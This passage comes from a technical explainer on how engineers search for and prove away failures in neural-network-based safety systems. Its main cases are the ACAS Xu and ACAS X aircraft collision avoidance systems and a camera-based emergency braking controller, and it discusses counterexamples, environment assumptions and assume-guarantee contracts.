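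2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep the ones where they would have issued the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If a path reaches that distance, an ordinary starting position leads to a near collision. Since rounding can create paths that don't exist in the original system, Bak and Tran replayed each path without rounding. They usually had a confirmed failure within a minute.

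In one failure, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is slow and the near collision happens anyway. In another, the system causes the near collision by turning the ownship back when it is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it.

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two situations:

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Aircraft converging vertically |
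|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any failure found by simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a failure found by backward analysis | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In the second situation, failures occurred about once in 21 million runs, so a single batch would have found none about 93% of the time. Even all 150 million runs found only failures with a fairly slow ownship. (One sentence in the paper describes the ownship as fast and the intruder as slow, but its numbers show the opposite.)

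This clearly outperforms uniform random sampling, but Bak and Tran didn't try a search guided by the distance between the aircraft. Such a search might have found more of the extreme cases, though it couldn't have shown that no others remained.

They also looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found another failure between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, but engineers could deploy the rounding step too, so that the code matches the verified model.

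The proof checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. If they started from slightly different positions, a check would often happen while they were in the zone, but the proof doesn't strictly rule out a near collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

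Narrow assumptions can also make a faulty system look safe. The same method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute when the aircraft's speeds were fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. That proof was correct, but the system fails at many other speeds.

### Whether a search needs an environment model

A search still relies on a model of the environment, because the simulator is one. The search for ACAS X failures, for example, depended on models of pilots and air traffic.

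A search places fewer requirements on its model than a proof does. Lee and colleagues require only that the simulator can sample the next state, so it can contain compiled software that no theorem prover could analyse. The model can also be less complete, because a believable counterexample requires only that the modelled behaviour can really happen, whereas a proof requires the model to include everything that can happen.

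An idealized assumption can strengthen a counterexample but weaken a proof. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder that flies straight. The near collisions they found are more worrying because the system fails even under these ideal conditions. Their proof for fast aircraft is less reassuring because a real intruder may turn.

A search that finds nothing loses this advantage, because its result is evidence only about behaviour that the simulator includes.

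### Searching the network and the control loop separately

Searching a complete system is difficult when one of its inputs is a camera image. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the problem by analysing the image classifier and the rest of the system separately. They tested this on a simulated emergency braking system that uses radar for obstacles within 30 m and a camera beyond that. Their method has five steps:

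1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and use the falsification tool Breach to find the initial speeds and distances at which the car avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the cases that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answer matters.
4. Generate pictures for distances in that region, and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
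5. Run the complete system on those cases to see whether the error causes a collision.

The fourth step searched over three properties of a road scene (the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness) instead of over pixels. It tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations, and the classifier AlexNet often missed cars in the middle of the road.

Some of these errors caused collisions and others were harmless. At 25 mph, missing a stationary car 40 m ahead led to a collision, but when the stationary car was 45 m ahead, the moving car stopped with 7.67 m to spare. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car at 4.88 m, which made no difference because the system was already relying on the radar. Measuring only classifier accuracy would have weighted all these errors equally.

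Dreossi and colleagues also checked what caused some collisions. At 27 mph and 45 m, they moved the obstacle sideways in the picture until the classifier recognised it. Robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09, so the collision depended on the missed detection.

The region of uncertainty can be too small, because a classifier that is always wrong isn't necessarily the worst case. One that alternates between right and wrong answers might make the car brake and release repeatedly, and cause a collision that wouldn't happen if the classifier were always right or always wrong. This is a realistic concern, since software that kept switching between decisions accounted for four of the six unsafe runs in the track tests by Fremont and colleagues. Dreossi and colleagues let engineers skip the second step and examine every case that is safe with perfect perception. That takes longer but avoids the problem,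 if the test pictures come as sequences in which the classifier's answer can change.

The separation could also support a proof. If engineers could prove that the control loop is safe outside the region of uncertainty whatever errors the classifier makes, they would need to examine the classifier only inside that region. Dreossi and colleagues leave this to future work. The proof would still require a way to cover all the relevant images, the premise that Păsăreanu and colleagues thought infeasible to prove.

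### Learning an assumption from simulations

When engineers don't know what a component should assume about its environment, they can try to learn it from simulations. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) treats this as a classification problem. Its algorithm tries increasingly complex STL formulas with the numbers left blank. It uses a decision tree to choose numbers so that the formula separates inputs on which the component meets its requirement from inputs on which it doesn't. When a counterexample shows that the formula is wrong, the algorithm uses the counterexample to learn a new formula.

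In the cut-in example, the program might start with the formula "the gap is at least *c*". If the simulated cars all hold their speed, it would settle on a *c* of about 8 m. A search that allows braking, among cut-ins that satisfy this formula, would soon find a collision at a gap of, say, 15 m. The program could then raise *c* to 26 m, or learn the more permissive formula "the gap is at least 26 m, or it is at least 8 m and the other car doesn't brake".

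The 2020 paper states that inputs satisfying a learned assumption are guaranteed to meet the requirement. That is justified only if a proof covers all such inputs. If the assumption was checked only by simulation search, it is a tested conjecture, and any conclusion an engineer draws by using it as a premise in the assume-guarantee rule is no more certain than the search.

Other recent work computes contracts directly from models. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) starts from a system's resilience, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that programs can handle efficiently.

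### Using counterexamples to repair a contract

A counterexample can show that a contract is too lenient or too strict. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the ACAS X mismatches into test encounters and ran them on the full system. ACAS X resolved many of these encounters with a later advisory, so the contract's condition had been too strict.

The 2016 study therefore proved a theorem with a new condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. With a pilot delay of three seconds and moderate accelerations, mismatches fell by about 98%, from 14.95 billion to 278 million.

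The remaining mismatches are more serious because, after the first advisory, no later one can prevent a near collision. In one, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship descends at 2,000. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can request later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is still slower than the intruder's, so the gap keeps shrinking until the aircraft nearly collide. If the first advisory had been to climb, they would have passed safely. Jeannin and colleagues gave encounters like this to the developers as tests.

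Engineers can sometimes reuse a proof after revising a condition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses one of the ACAS X theorems to show how a proof for one formulation of the safe region can carry over to an equivalent one. This saves effort when the revision doesn't change the condition's meaning, but a new condition like the one above still needs a new proof.

Engineers can also repair a contract by narrowing its assumptions, as Bak and Tran did when they limited the ownship's speed. This is always possible, because engineers can choose an assumption that excludes every known failure. But the speed Bak and Tran assumed, 1,000 feet per second, is about 1,100 km/h. That is faster than airliners normally cruise, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, most of which are far slower, so the theorem is correct but covers almost no real flights. After narrowing an assumption, engineers should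 measure how often real operation satisfies it.

If the system does not give safe advisories often enough, it has to change. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues suggested adding the safe regions to the calculation that produces the table, or checking each advisory during flight and replacing any that fail. The second option would protect against errors in the table, including those between its entries, but only while the theorem's assumptions hold.

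### Whether a failure is only a missing assumption

A failure found by search doesn't refute a contract-based proof. It means that an assumption was false or missing, and the theorem is sound again once that is corrected. With a contract, an engineer can tell which assumption the failure broke and which team has to respond, whereas a failure found without contracts may take weeks to trace.

Critics can reply that someone had to find the failure first. If engineers may add an assumption after every accident, no accident can count as evidence against the method. A theorem helps people on the road only if its assumptions were complete before the accident.

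The cases in this field support both sides. Jeannin and colleagues listed multiple intruders among the limitations of their proof, so anyone who read it knew that encounters between three aircraft needed separate tests. The conflicts between SafeDrive's driving features support the critics, because the engineers hadn't known about them and no list of assumptions would have revealed them.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) aims to systematise the assumptions behind guarantees for systems like these. A better list of assumptions would give a search more places to start. Engineers could test these assumptions first, since each one marks a known limit of the proof, but they should keep part of the simulation budget for a search that varies everything the simulator allows, in case there are conflicts nobody has thought to list.
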